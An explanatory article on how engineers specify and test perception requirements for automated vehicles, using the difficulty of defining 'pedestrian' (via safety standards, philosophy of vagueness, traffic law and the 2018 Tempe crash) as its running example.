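# Writing perception requirements for concepts such as pedestrian and drivable space

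## What must a perception requirement say?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software takes over some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating from a human driver. To choose a path, the software needs a description of the vehicle's surroundings. The perception function is the part of the software that provides this description, by turning sensor data into statements about objects, positions and surfaces. A perception requirement is a written condition that this function must meet, such as detecting every pedestrian within a certain distance. Engineers write these requirements so that a tester can later check whether the finished function meets them.

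Writing requirements for brakes or headlamps is routine. Perception requirements are harder to write because engineers usually train a system to recognize pedestrians from examples instead of programming the recognition by hand. They do this largely because nobody has written a complete rule for what a pedestrian is, yet the requirement still uses the word.

### From the sensors to the brakes

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data that perception algorithms merge into a world model. This model is typically a list of the road users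 and other movable objects near the vehicle. The planner uses the list to choose the vehicle's path and speed.

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The camera records a patch of pixels and the lidar a few dozen points from her coat. The detector, the component that finds objects in such data, outputs a record with four main entries:

- a class, here "pedestrian";
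- a box that encloses her, either a rectangle in the image or a cuboid in space;
- a position in metres relative to the vehicle;
- a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which ranks this detection against weaker or stronger ones.

Tracking software compares successive records and estimates the pedestrian's velocity, say 1.4 metres per second. Prediction software extrapolates her path from that velocity. The vehicle would reach her in a little over two seconds, and by then she will have walked 3 metres, far enough to be in its lane. The planner therefore selects a lower speed, and the controller converts that into brake pressure.

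Every component after the detector depends on its record of the pedestrian. Hoss and colleagues sort the uncertainties in this record into state, existence and classification. If the estimated velocity is too low (state), the prediction places the pedestrian at the kerb when she is already in the lane. If the record is missing (existence), the planner will not brake for her. If the record classes her as a cyclist (classification), the prediction may assume a speed and direction that no pedestrian would take.

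Developers can also train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. This design has no intermediate list of objects, so there is no obvious place to attach a requirement about pedestrians. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) advised that the car industry's functional-safety standard should not encourage this design, because the standard relies on a stable division into components.

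### How engineers train and score a detector

The usual method is supervised learning. A company records many hours of driving and gives the recordings to annotators, who draw a box around each pedestrian and pick a class for it. They follow a labelling guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what to label, which class to use, and how to draw the label. A training program then runs the model on an image, measures how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

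Engineers hold back some labelled recordings and score the trained model against their labels, which serve as the ground truth. The model therefore learns "pedestrian" from the annotators' decisions and is also judged by them.

To score a detector, a tester must first decide whether a detected box matches a labelled person. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the detected and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a detected box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. The IoU is therefore 0.6, which counts as a match under a common threshold of 0.5.

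A matched detection is a true positive. A box that matches no labelled person is a false positive, or ghost object, and a labelled person without a matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose the annotators marked 10 pedestrians and the detector output 9 boxes, of which 8 match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Precision is 8/9, or about 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. If the tester raises the threshold to 0.7, the shifted box from above no longer matches. It becomes a false positive and its pedestrian a false negative, so precision drops to 7/9 and recall to 7/10, although the detector hasn't changed. If the tester instead keeps the threshold at 0.5 and discards low-confidence boxes, and this removes the one false positive and one correct box, precision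 rises to 1.0 while recall falls to 0.7.

False negatives and false positives have different consequences on the road. A false negative can mean that the vehicle hits someone, while a false positive can mean that it brakes hard for no reason with another car close behind. Precision and recall in their plain form also give a person 5 metres away the same weight as one 80 metres away. They are useful summaries of a detector's performance, but a threshold on either becomes a safety requirement only once somebody has argued why that value is enough.

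Salay and colleagues add reasons for caution about any such score. The training set covers only some of the inputs a vehicle may meet, and it may under-represent the safety-critical ones, which are often rare. The error rate measured in testing is an estimate with a statistical guarantee at best, and the rate in operation can differ. Models have improved a great deal since 2017, but no finite set of recordings contains every street scene.

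### From a hazard to something a tester can check

Safety engineers derive requirements from the harm they want to prevent. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the steps in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers first define the vehicle system under study, then analyze driving situations, identify hazards and classify hazardous events. The classification assigns each hazard a risk level from A to D, with D the highest. The engineers then determine safety goals and derive functional safety requirements from them. Salay and colleagues explain that each safety goal inherits the level of its hazard, and each requirement inherits the level of its goal, so that the most dangerous failures get the most rigorous development and testing.

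In an invented example, the hazard is that a vehicle does not brake for a person crossing a town street. The safety goal is that the vehicle shall not hit pedestrians while it drives within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather and traffic in which the function is meant to work. That goal is too broad for any single test, so the engineers split it into requirements for the brakes, the planner and the perception function. The brakes must reach a certain deceleration within a certain time. The planner must keep a certain clearance from every pedestrian on the object list. The perception function must put every pedestrian on that list early enough, with a position accurate to within 0.5 m. The 0.5 m is illustrative; a real project would derive the figure from the speeds and distances at which the vehicle can still avoid a collision.

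Each requirement in the split traces back to the hazard and should have a test that can fail. Salay and colleagues, citing earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, observe that ISO 26262 assumes a full specification of each component's behaviour, against which engineers can verify every refinement. The brakes satisfy this assumption, but a trained detector does not if a training set stands in for the specification, because the set is necessarily incomplete and it is unclear how anyone could use it to show that the hazard is always mitigated. Salay and colleagues do not conclude that requirements are pointless here. Engineers can still write "identify pedestrians" as the top-level requirement, trace it to the hazard, and specify carefully what data to collect. But they lack a way to get from the word "pedestrian" to a test that decides every case.

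That analysis dealt with the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. The second edition's list of main changes includes trucks, motorcycles and semiconductors, but not machine learning.

Two further documents now cover ground that ISO 26262 leaves open. Their division of labour is easiest to see with a detector that misses a man in dark clothing:

- **ISO 26262** asks manufacturers to control hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a hardware fault or a software bug. It excludes nominal performance. If the camera and computer work exactly as built and the detector misses the man anyway, the standard has little to offer.
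- **ISO 21448**, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to that miss. It asks for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, that is, from an incomplete specification or limited performance with no component broken. A poor definition of "pedestrian" can therefore be the cause of a hazard in its own right.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the trained model itself. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems from which a manufacturer can build an argument that no unreasonable risk remains. The draft that ISO dated August 2024 has subclauses on metrics and thresholds and on deriving safety requirements, and a whole clause on data.

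These editions are current, but ISO is working on successors to all of them. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force while national bodies vote on drafts of the next one. The ballots on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* are dated 14 October 2026. The revision of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an earlier stage and has been a working draft since July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and in October registered two parts of a planned full standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* for vocabulary and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* for general requirements.

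When Hoss and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, manufacturers still largely decided for themselves how to test perception in practice. The forerunner of ISO 21448 gave example aspects to consider but did not specify the tests. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, required manufacturers who claimed acceptable perception performance to support the claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates, in the version the survey covered. Someone must decide which objects were there to detect before either rate can be calculated.

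### What to perceive, and how well

Czarnecki and Salay model perception as a triangle whose corners are the real-world situation, the sensor data and the concept, which is the structure that the output must fill in. They divide a perception requirement into two specifications. The concept specification states what the function must perceive. For pedestrians, that may include pose, extent, state of motion and activity, along with features that affect how hard the task is in the given ODD, such as lighting, occlusion, clothing and crowd density. The performance specification states how well, how far away and how soon the function must perceive it, by setting a detection range for each kind of scenario and limits on uncertainty and timing.

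The running example divides cleanly. "Accurate within 0.5 m" is performance, and "pedestrian" is concept.

The performance half is incomplete because it doesn't specify which point of the body must be located accurately, or how often. The choice of point matters because the edge of a person 0.6 m wide is 0.3 m from the centre, which is more than half the tolerance. Czarnecki and Salay note that engineering measurement has largely stopped treating "accuracy" as a quantity, since the true value is generally unknown, and uses estimates of uncertainty instead. A tighter version might read, "Out to 50 metres in daylight, the reported centre of the body lies within 0.5 m of the reference position in 99% of measurements, no later than 0.2 seconds after the person comes into view." A separate requirement on recall is also needed, because position error can't be measured for a person the detector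 missed.

The tester also cannot simply use the overlap score (IoU) to check this. Seen from above, a person fills a square of roughly 0.6 m. Shifting a box of that size sideways by 0.5 m reduces the IoU to about 0.09, a clear miss under the usual threshold, even though the position still meets the requirement. An IoU of 0.5 would allow a shift of only 0.2 m. Engineers know how to do all of this work, with better reference sensors and agreed conventions.

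Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This excludes drivers and motorcyclists. Read strictly, it also excludes a person waiting at the edge of the kerb, even though a planner badly needs information about that person. Adding clauses to the definition solves only part of the problem, since everyday categories like this seem to need examples as well as rules, as Salay and colleagues report.

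If the requirement doesn't make clear who counts as a pedestrian, the test result is unclear too. Suppose a test has 100 people in view and the function locates 94 of them within 0.5 m. The six failures are all children on kick scooters. If they count as pedestrians, the result is 94% and the function fails a 99% requirement. If they count as riders, they are excluded, the result is 94 out of 94, and the function passes. A more precise position sensor would not help decide which result is correct. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines an error as a discrepancy from the true, specified or theoretically correct value. The distance to a child has a true value that a laser scanner can closely approximate, but whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian depends on what somebody specified.

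Czarnecki and Salay use the term conceptual uncertainty to mean that different stakeholders can read the same definition differently. They say it leaves developers unsure which situations belong in the training and test data, and makes annotators more likely to label the same scene differently. The model then learns from those labels. They propose assessing the uncertainty by having experts review the definition, or measuring it by how often annotators disagree, which requires more than one person to label the same recording.

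## Why can the word "pedestrian" not simply be defined?

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried a dictionary definition of "pedestrian". They use pedestrian detection to show how hard it is to specify a learned function. They belong to a working group on certification with members from Airbus, Renault, Continental and the French railways, among others.

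### From "person going on foot" to "human"

Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This definition distinguishes a woman on a crossing from a driver or a cyclist, and it gives a tester something visible to check. But it excludes people in wheelchairs, so a detector that ignored all of them would still meet a requirement worded this way. Delseny and colleagues remark in a footnote that such a specification may be invalid rather than ambiguous, since its wording is clear but it specifies the wrong thing.

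The requirement's writer next tries the wider word "person", which includes wheelchair users again but no longer distinguishes people on the street from people in vehicles. Read literally, the requirement now covers all forty passengers on a passing bus, and a list of them is of little use to a planner. The writer could exclude vehicle occupants, but would then have to define "vehicle" and decide whether a wheelchair is one.

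Looking up "person" leads to "human", which Delseny and colleagues say does not help much. Each step replaces a word with a supposedly more basic one, but never reaches a word that needs no further explanation. They add that every definition outside mathematics has this problem. It does little harm to a brake requirement, whose terms can be defined in metres and seconds. It matters more where there is what they call a large semantic gap between the concept in the specification and the data the system receives, such as a camera image, which is a grid of colour values. Even if biologists could define "human" by a DNA test, that would not help the system identify a figure 30 metres away.

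### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

A definition that covers the right people can still leave a case undecided, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. "Going on foot" can describe what somebody is doing at this moment or how they are travelling. A man waiting at the kerb for a gap in the traffic is going on foot only in the second sense. Whoever writes the requirement can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning and spelling it out, for instance as "walking, running or standing".

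Vagueness is harder to remove. A vague term has borderline cases that no further fact about the object would settle. Suppose a woman pushing her bicycle along the road puts one foot on a pedal, pushes off with the other, swings her leg over the saddle and sits down. She starts as a pedestrian and ends as a cyclist, but there is no exact moment when she becomes one. If this takes three seconds and the camera records 30 frames a second, an annotator has 90 frames to label, and no two neighbouring frames differ enough to justify a change of class. A faster camera would only add more frames. The ancient puzzle of the heap has the same form. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* sets it out in three statements: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes that, and one grain is not a heap.

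Engineers can deal with this by setting an exact cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 m. Engineers could likewise require that the woman be labelled a cyclist from the first frame in which neither foot touches the ground. Annotators could apply that rule, though they might disagree by a frame or two. But the cutoff is arbitrary. It makes her a cyclist during the first glide, before she has reached the saddle. If the detector changes her class six frames later, it counts as wrong for 0.2 seconds, although it is hard to say what it got wrong about her. The mathematician Émile Borel thought that questions about such words are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". He proposed a smooth curve instead of a cutoff, and a tester who followed him would accept a gradual change from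 pedestrian to cyclist over the three seconds.

Open texture is the possibility that a term that is clear today will meet an unforeseen case that its meaning does not settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in a 1945 paper that later appeared in a collection as *Verifiability* (Waismann, 1968). He imagines a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" does not settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He makes the same point about gold, which seems precisely defined until somebody finds a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts quote his contrast with vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." They explain that nobody can sharpen the term in advance,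 because nobody knows where the doubt will come from.

Suppose a company starts selling powered boots that carry a standing person at 25 km/h. The wearer is on foot and has no vehicle in the usual sense, but moves like a cyclist. An engineer can add a clause about powered boots to her definition once she has thought of them, but she can't do the same for a device nobody has thought of. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, raise this problem for the whole list of relevant objects. Engineers usually compile the list by example (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs), and it is unclear when it is complete enough. They cite e-scooters as a new device that changed traffic, and conclude that developers will have to adapt their systems during the systems' lifetime.

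Open texture therefore requires a procedure for watching for new kinds of road user, deciding how to class them, and updating the training data and tests. According to Shapiro and Roberts, ordinary speakers may decide whether a word covers a new case, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms. For example, speakers coined "biological mother" and "gestational mother" once the woman who provides the egg and the woman who carries the child could be different people.

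Many philosophers make an exception for words that name natural kinds. On their view, scientists discover what gold is (today, the element with a certain atomic number), and this settles the unforeseen cases too. If "human" is such a word, the chain of dictionary definitions might end in biology. Shapiro and Roberts leave the metaphysics open, but they note that people classify things for different purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. "Pedestrian" names a role in traffic, and biological facts don't settle whether somebody in powered boots has that role.

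*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction also matters for perception. If a detector is unsure whether a shape 80 metres away is a person or a post, anyone can find out by walking up to it, but a closer look at the person in powered boots would not settle whether they are a pedestrian.

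### Wording and purpose

Lawyers have long dealt with rules whose words do not fit every case. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) describes the dispute. Hart held that the wording clearly covers an ordinary car, even if people disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought that the rule obviously allowed it and that nobody could see this without asking what the rule was for.

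Hart also used the term "open texture", but *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that he meant something quite different from Waismann. On this reading, Hart was mainly giving a policy reason for leaving judges some discretion. A judge can wait until a hard case arises to decide it, but a detector has to output a class within a fraction of a second, so its developers can leave hard cases only to the people who later score the result.

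The wording of a requirement to detect pedestrians can cover too few or too many people for its purpose, which is to prevent collisions. Defining a pedestrian as a "person going on foot" excludes wheelchair users, even though the vehicle must avoid hitting them. It also includes a man on a footbridge high above the road, whom the vehicle could not hit.

Struchiner and colleagues ran four experiments on how people judge such mismatches. In one, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs so that they do not bother customers, then judged four cases each from a set of eight. A misbehaving dog broke the rule according to 97% of responses, and a goldfish did according to 7%. For a guide dog, which the wording forbids although it bothers nobody, the figure was 48%.

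In another experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases involving four rules, including the one about vehicles and a ban on shoes in the house. A guest who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the wording of the shoe rule but leaves the floor clean. A guest who comes in with muddy bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. The estimated probability that people would see a violation was 0.62 for cases like the new shoes and 0.22 for cases like the muddy feet, so the wording affected judgments more than the rule's purpose did.

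That result depended on how the researchers asked the question. In one experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 whether somebody had broken the rule. Without a question about moral blame, cases that broke only the rule's wording scored 3.46, and cases that defeated only its purpose scored 3.54. When the researchers also asked about blame, the first score rose to 4.58, while the second barely changed, at 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral view separately take the question about the rule to be about its text. In a further experiment, on 24 borderline cases, judgements that somebody had broken the rule correlated about equally with other participants' views on the wording (0.55) and on blame (0.61). *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, a study in which people compared pairs of possible vehicles, also found that both the rule's wording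 and the intention behind it influenced their judgements.

These volunteers were recruited mostly through social media and judged short stories, not street scenes, so the percentages don't measure how often annotators would disagree over a pedestrian. But the experiments give reason to doubt that "use common sense" is enough instruction for hard cases. An annotator who thinks about the meaning of the word may label a person differently from one who thinks about the collision, and adding another question to the form could change the answers.

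### Samples in place of a definition

When engineers cannot write the definition, they collect examples instead. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, examines how this affects the safety process by comparing object recognition with an airbag. The requirement "The airbag must open in the case of an accident" also contains an imprecise word, but engineers replace "accident" with an acceleration above some threshold. This is crude, and the paper cites a German court case in which a pothole set off an airbag and caused an accident. Still, the threshold is a complete replacement because it determines whether the airbag opens at every possible acceleration, and engineers can study beforehand where it will be wrong.

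For object recognition, developers have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving with a class for each object, and nothing specifies the right answer for an image outside the collection. Spanfelner and colleagues call this an underspecified model. They illustrate the danger with a straight line that closely fits a set of points taken from a sine curve. As an invented example, take the points of the sine curve at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The line y = x passes within 0.005 of all four. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the sine curve gives 0.14, but a tester who has only the four points will find nothing wrong with the line.

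The same can be written for a detector f and a collection of samples S:

- Verification can show that f(s) agrees with the label of s, for the samples s in S.
- The safety goal needs f(x) to be adequate for every situation x in the operational design domain.

Many functions satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Scoring the detector on held-back recordings helps, but these are samples too.

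Samples therefore leave a gap in the chain of refinements that ISO 26262 calls for between a safety goal and the software. Spanfelner and colleagues note that testing every neuron in an untrained network shows only that the individual neurons work. Software that handles all the sample data correctly meets the only specification the programmers have, but it can still violate the safety goal. Somebody must define what counts as adequate and then show that the software meets that definition.

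They propose accepting some residual risk and measuring it. Engineers would identify the factors that make recognition harder, build a test suite from combinations of these factors, and estimate how often the whole system would violate its safety goal. The engineers would then compare that estimate with an accepted rate and keep monitoring after release. A later standard, ISO 21448, addresses this kind of insufficiency.

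The proposal deals with a detector that generalizes badly, but it helps less with defining "pedestrian", because counting false detections requires deciding which ones were false. In its main example, a radar mistakes a drinks can or a gully cover for a car, which everyone agrees is an error. Another example is the dummy car that developers use in tests, which looks like a real car to the sensor but causes no damage in a collision. Whether braking for a dummy is an error depends on whether the requirement was about cars or about things that are dangerous to hit.

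Later work treats the samples as a form of specification. Delseny and colleagues make the dataset part of the specification and ask that it be correct, complete and consistent like any other requirement. Marko and colleagues call the training data an implicit specification and say it is unclear how anyone could express it in a formal language. Using the data as the specification is circular, because a reviewer needs some standard other than the labels to check that the labels are correct.

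### Drivers manage without a definition

Human drivers avoid pedestrians every day, yet hardly any of them could define the word, so perhaps nobody needs the definition that engineers are asking for. Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, lends this objection some support. He considers a rule of the form "'red' applies to a thing if and only if the thing meets condition φ", and asks what φ could be. The only condition that captures what people understand by "red" is being red, which doesn't help somebody who doesn't know the word. People still use it competently. Examiners don't ask learner drivers to define "pedestrian", and a detector that has learned from examples might not need a definition either.

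Although a driver needs only the competence, an assessor needs a criterion for judging it. Delseny and colleagues report that ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, describes a specification as a collection of requirements that together constitute the criteria defining a system's functions and attributes. Wright's argument doesn't rule out such a criterion. He distinguishes a condition that captures the meaning of "red" from one that merely picks out the red things, and the second would be enough for a tester. A colour measurement might pick out the red things, but nobody has a rule that picks out the pedestrians in every street scene.

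The objector can reply that driving examiners also have no written criterion for "pedestrian" and use their own judgement, so a test team could ask competent people to label the images. That method works well for clear cases. But an examiner can also rely on the understanding she shares with the learner. If he stops for a man on foot, she can assume that he would stop for a woman in a wheelchair, but the same can't be assumed of a detector trained on very few wheelchairs. She also marks what the learner does, so he passes if he slows down for the woman mounting her bicycle, whatever he would have called her. A team that scores the detector's classes, however, has to label each of those 90 frames, and a second team repeating the test should arrive at the same labels.

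## Who counts as a pedestrian?

Traffic law defines who has a pedestrian's rights, so an engineer who copied the legal definition into a requirement could cite an authority for it. But the definitions differ between jurisdictions, and legislators write them mainly to settle who must give way and who may use which part of the road. A planner also uses the pedestrian class to estimate how fast and in which direction somebody will move, and so how much braking distance to keep in reserve.

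### Pedestrians in traffic law

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for the states that have joined it. Drivers must approach a crossing without signals slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians using it or about to use it. The convention defines "driver", "cycle" and "unladen weight", but not "pedestrian". The later text on Overheid.nl (2016), a Dutch government website, doesn't define it either.

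The United Nations' *European Agreement supplementing the Convention on Road Traffic* (1971) lists some of the people whom states must treat as pedestrians: people pushing a pram, a wheelchair or a bicycle, and disabled people in wheelchairs that are hand-propelled or move at walking pace. An amendment in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, repeats this list.

The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for US states, defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot", which leaves out wheelchair users, as the dictionary definition does. The wording comes from the code's last edition, of 2000, as reproduced by NCUTCD (2021), a national committee on traffic control. Some states have added to this definition. The New York State Senate's *Pedestrian*, a section of the state's traffic law, includes the words "or in a wheelchair". A 2018 amendment to the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code*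 (1949) added a sentence about people with a mobility disability who use a power-driven device. Read literally, the Michigan definition still omits people who use manual wheelchairs.

California defines pedestrians more broadly. Section 467, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, includes anyone on foot or using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. It also includes people who use a motorized wheelchair, tricycle or quadricycle because of a physical disability.

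These texts classify a child on an unpowered kick scooter differently. In California she is a pedestrian, because her scooter is human-powered and not a bicycle. The Vienna Convention defines a cycle as a vehicle with at least two wheels that the people on it propel solely by muscle, "in particular" with pedals or hand-cranks. A kick scooter arguably fits this definition, which would make her the driver of a cycle. The Uniform Vehicle Code expressly excludes scooters from its definition of a bicycle, but she isn't clearly "afoot" either.

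| | Vienna Convention with European Agreement | Uniform Vehicle Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Man in a hand-propelled wheelchair | Pedestrian | Not afoot | Pedestrian |
| Child riding a kick scooter | Arguably a cyclist | Apparently neither pedestrian nor cyclist | Pedestrian |
| Rider on a horse | Driver | Not afoot | Not a pedestrian |

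The table is based only on the definitions, and other provisions or court decisions may lead to a different answer in some cases. If a requirement copied a legal definition, the result of the earlier test, in which a detector missed six children on scooters, would depend on which definition it used. The detector would fail under California's definition but pass if the scooters counted as cycles.

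### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She is a pedestrian under every definition in the table, but the vehicle's software never classified her as one. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her instead.

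| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the test vehicle's path |
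| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

An object's class determined which path the software could predict for it. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as static, and considered it a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the way. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

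Each time the software changed the object's class, it also disregarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was moving towards the vehicle's lane throughout, but the software repeatedly treated her as an object with no history.

The delay left too little distance to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the vehicle was travelling at about 20 m/s and was roughly 50 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the vehicle could still have stopped in about 42 metres. When the software first recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have required about 27 metres.

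Other things went wrong besides the misclassification. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at the centre console for most of the last six seconds.

The NTSB explains the missing class by the woman's location: she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is somewhat at odds with the rule for predicting such crossings, but in practice the design counted a person on foot as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Crossings there were foreseeable because the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with four signs that prohibited crossing. The United Nations convention even has a rule for people who cross away from a marked crossing. They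 must first make sure they won't impede vehicles.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It told the NTSB that in its own simulation, a newer version classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained other changes too, so this result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. But keeping the history helps with borderline cases, because the software can predict that somebody is crossing before it has settled on a class for them.

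### People on wheels

The class assigned to a person matters most before the software has measured that person's velocity. Suppose a girl on a kick scooter comes out from behind a parked van, 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. If the software assumes a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, it predicts that she will cover 3 metres before the vehicle reaches her. At 3.5 m/s, a plausible speed for a scooter, she would cover about 7.5 metres. If she starts 6 metres from the lane, the software must assume the scooter speed to predict that she will be in front of the vehicle.

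A powered wheelchair raises the same problem. The Uniform Vehicle Code, as reproduced by NCUTCD, defines a motorized wheelchair as one that cannot exceed 8 mph (3.6 m/s), which is about two and a half times walking speed. A skateboarder can move just as fast while standing upright with both legs still, and so may look like someone waiting.

Classification errors matter less when deciding right of way. If a planner gives way at a crossing to a scooter rider who legally counts as a cyclist, the vehicle loses a few seconds. A requirement can therefore group all these people together for giving way, as long as it doesn't also assign them all a walking speed.

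An overall score can hide failures on small groups. If a test includes 1,000 people, five of them in wheelchairs, a detector that finds everyone except those five has a recall of 99.5% but misses every wheelchair user. Requiring a minimum recall for each group would expose this failure, but the tester would need many more examples. To show with 95% confidence that recall for wheelchair users is at least 99%, the detector must find 299 of them without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. These must be independent encounters, so 300 frames of one man crossing a street would not be enough.

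### People at work

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports that vague definitions lead to gaps and errors in labelling, and gives as an example uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. The researchers interviewed 20 people at six companies and four research organizations about how the industry specifies its labels. The interviews show that practitioners recognize the problem, but not how many labels it affects.

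Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This clearly includes a worker resurfacing a lane, but the label is not enough to predict his path. Someone crossing the lane will usually be out of it in a few seconds, so the vehicle may only need to slow down slightly. The worker may stay there all morning and may step backwards without looking. The planner therefore needs input indicating that he is working there, whether or not he is classed as a pedestrian.

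Misclassifying a police officer who is directing traffic can endanger other people. Under the United Nations convention, an officer's instructions take precedence over signs, traffic lights and road markings. The convention recommends that an officer's raised arm mean stop for everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely. If the software records the officer only as a pedestrian standing in a junction, the planner may steer around him on a green light and into the cross traffic he has just waved through. The convention makes recognition easier by requiring officials who direct traffic to be easily identifiable at a distance, by day and by night. However, a high-visibility jacket alone is not enough to identify an officer, because construction workers wear them too.

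A person riding a horse on a road is legally a driver under the convention, whose definition of a driver includes anyone who guides a saddle animal on a road. A detector trained on people might find only the rider and draw a box that leaves out most of the horse. The planner needs the position of the whole animal, because the vehicle should pass slowly and leave more room than it would for most pedestrians in case the horse takes fright.

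### People who are sitting, lying down or carried

The requirement has to cover people in any posture, because it would be unacceptable for a detector to ignore a man who has collapsed in the road just because he isn't on foot. The performance figures then need to be rechecked, since they may assume that everyone is upright. If the man is 1.7 metres long and the planner places a standing person's 0.6-metre square at his centre, more than half a metre of him extends beyond the square at each end. The planner could then steer over his legs even if the reported position had no error and so met a 0.5-metre accuracy requirement.

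A person lying in the lane has a predicted speed of zero and, unlike somebody standing there, won't step aside at the last moment, so the vehicle has to do all the avoiding. The most dangerous mistake would be to class him as debris, since a planner may reasonably drive over a flattened cardboard box. In software like the Tempe vehicle's, classing him as "other" would also be a serious mistake if he lay just beside the predicted path, because the planner would not treat him as an obstacle.

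Some traffic laws also require drivers to recognize a person's condition. The *Utah Code* requires appropriate precaution when a driver sees a child or an "obviously confused, incapacitated, or intoxicated person". It also gives blind pedestrians the right of way if they carry a clearly visible white cane. The United Nations agreement of 1971 calls for extra care towards children, disabled people and the aged. An engineer can write a test for detecting a white cane, but "obviously confused" is much harder to test. A requirement could cover part of it by requiring the planner to leave more room for anyone moving erratically.

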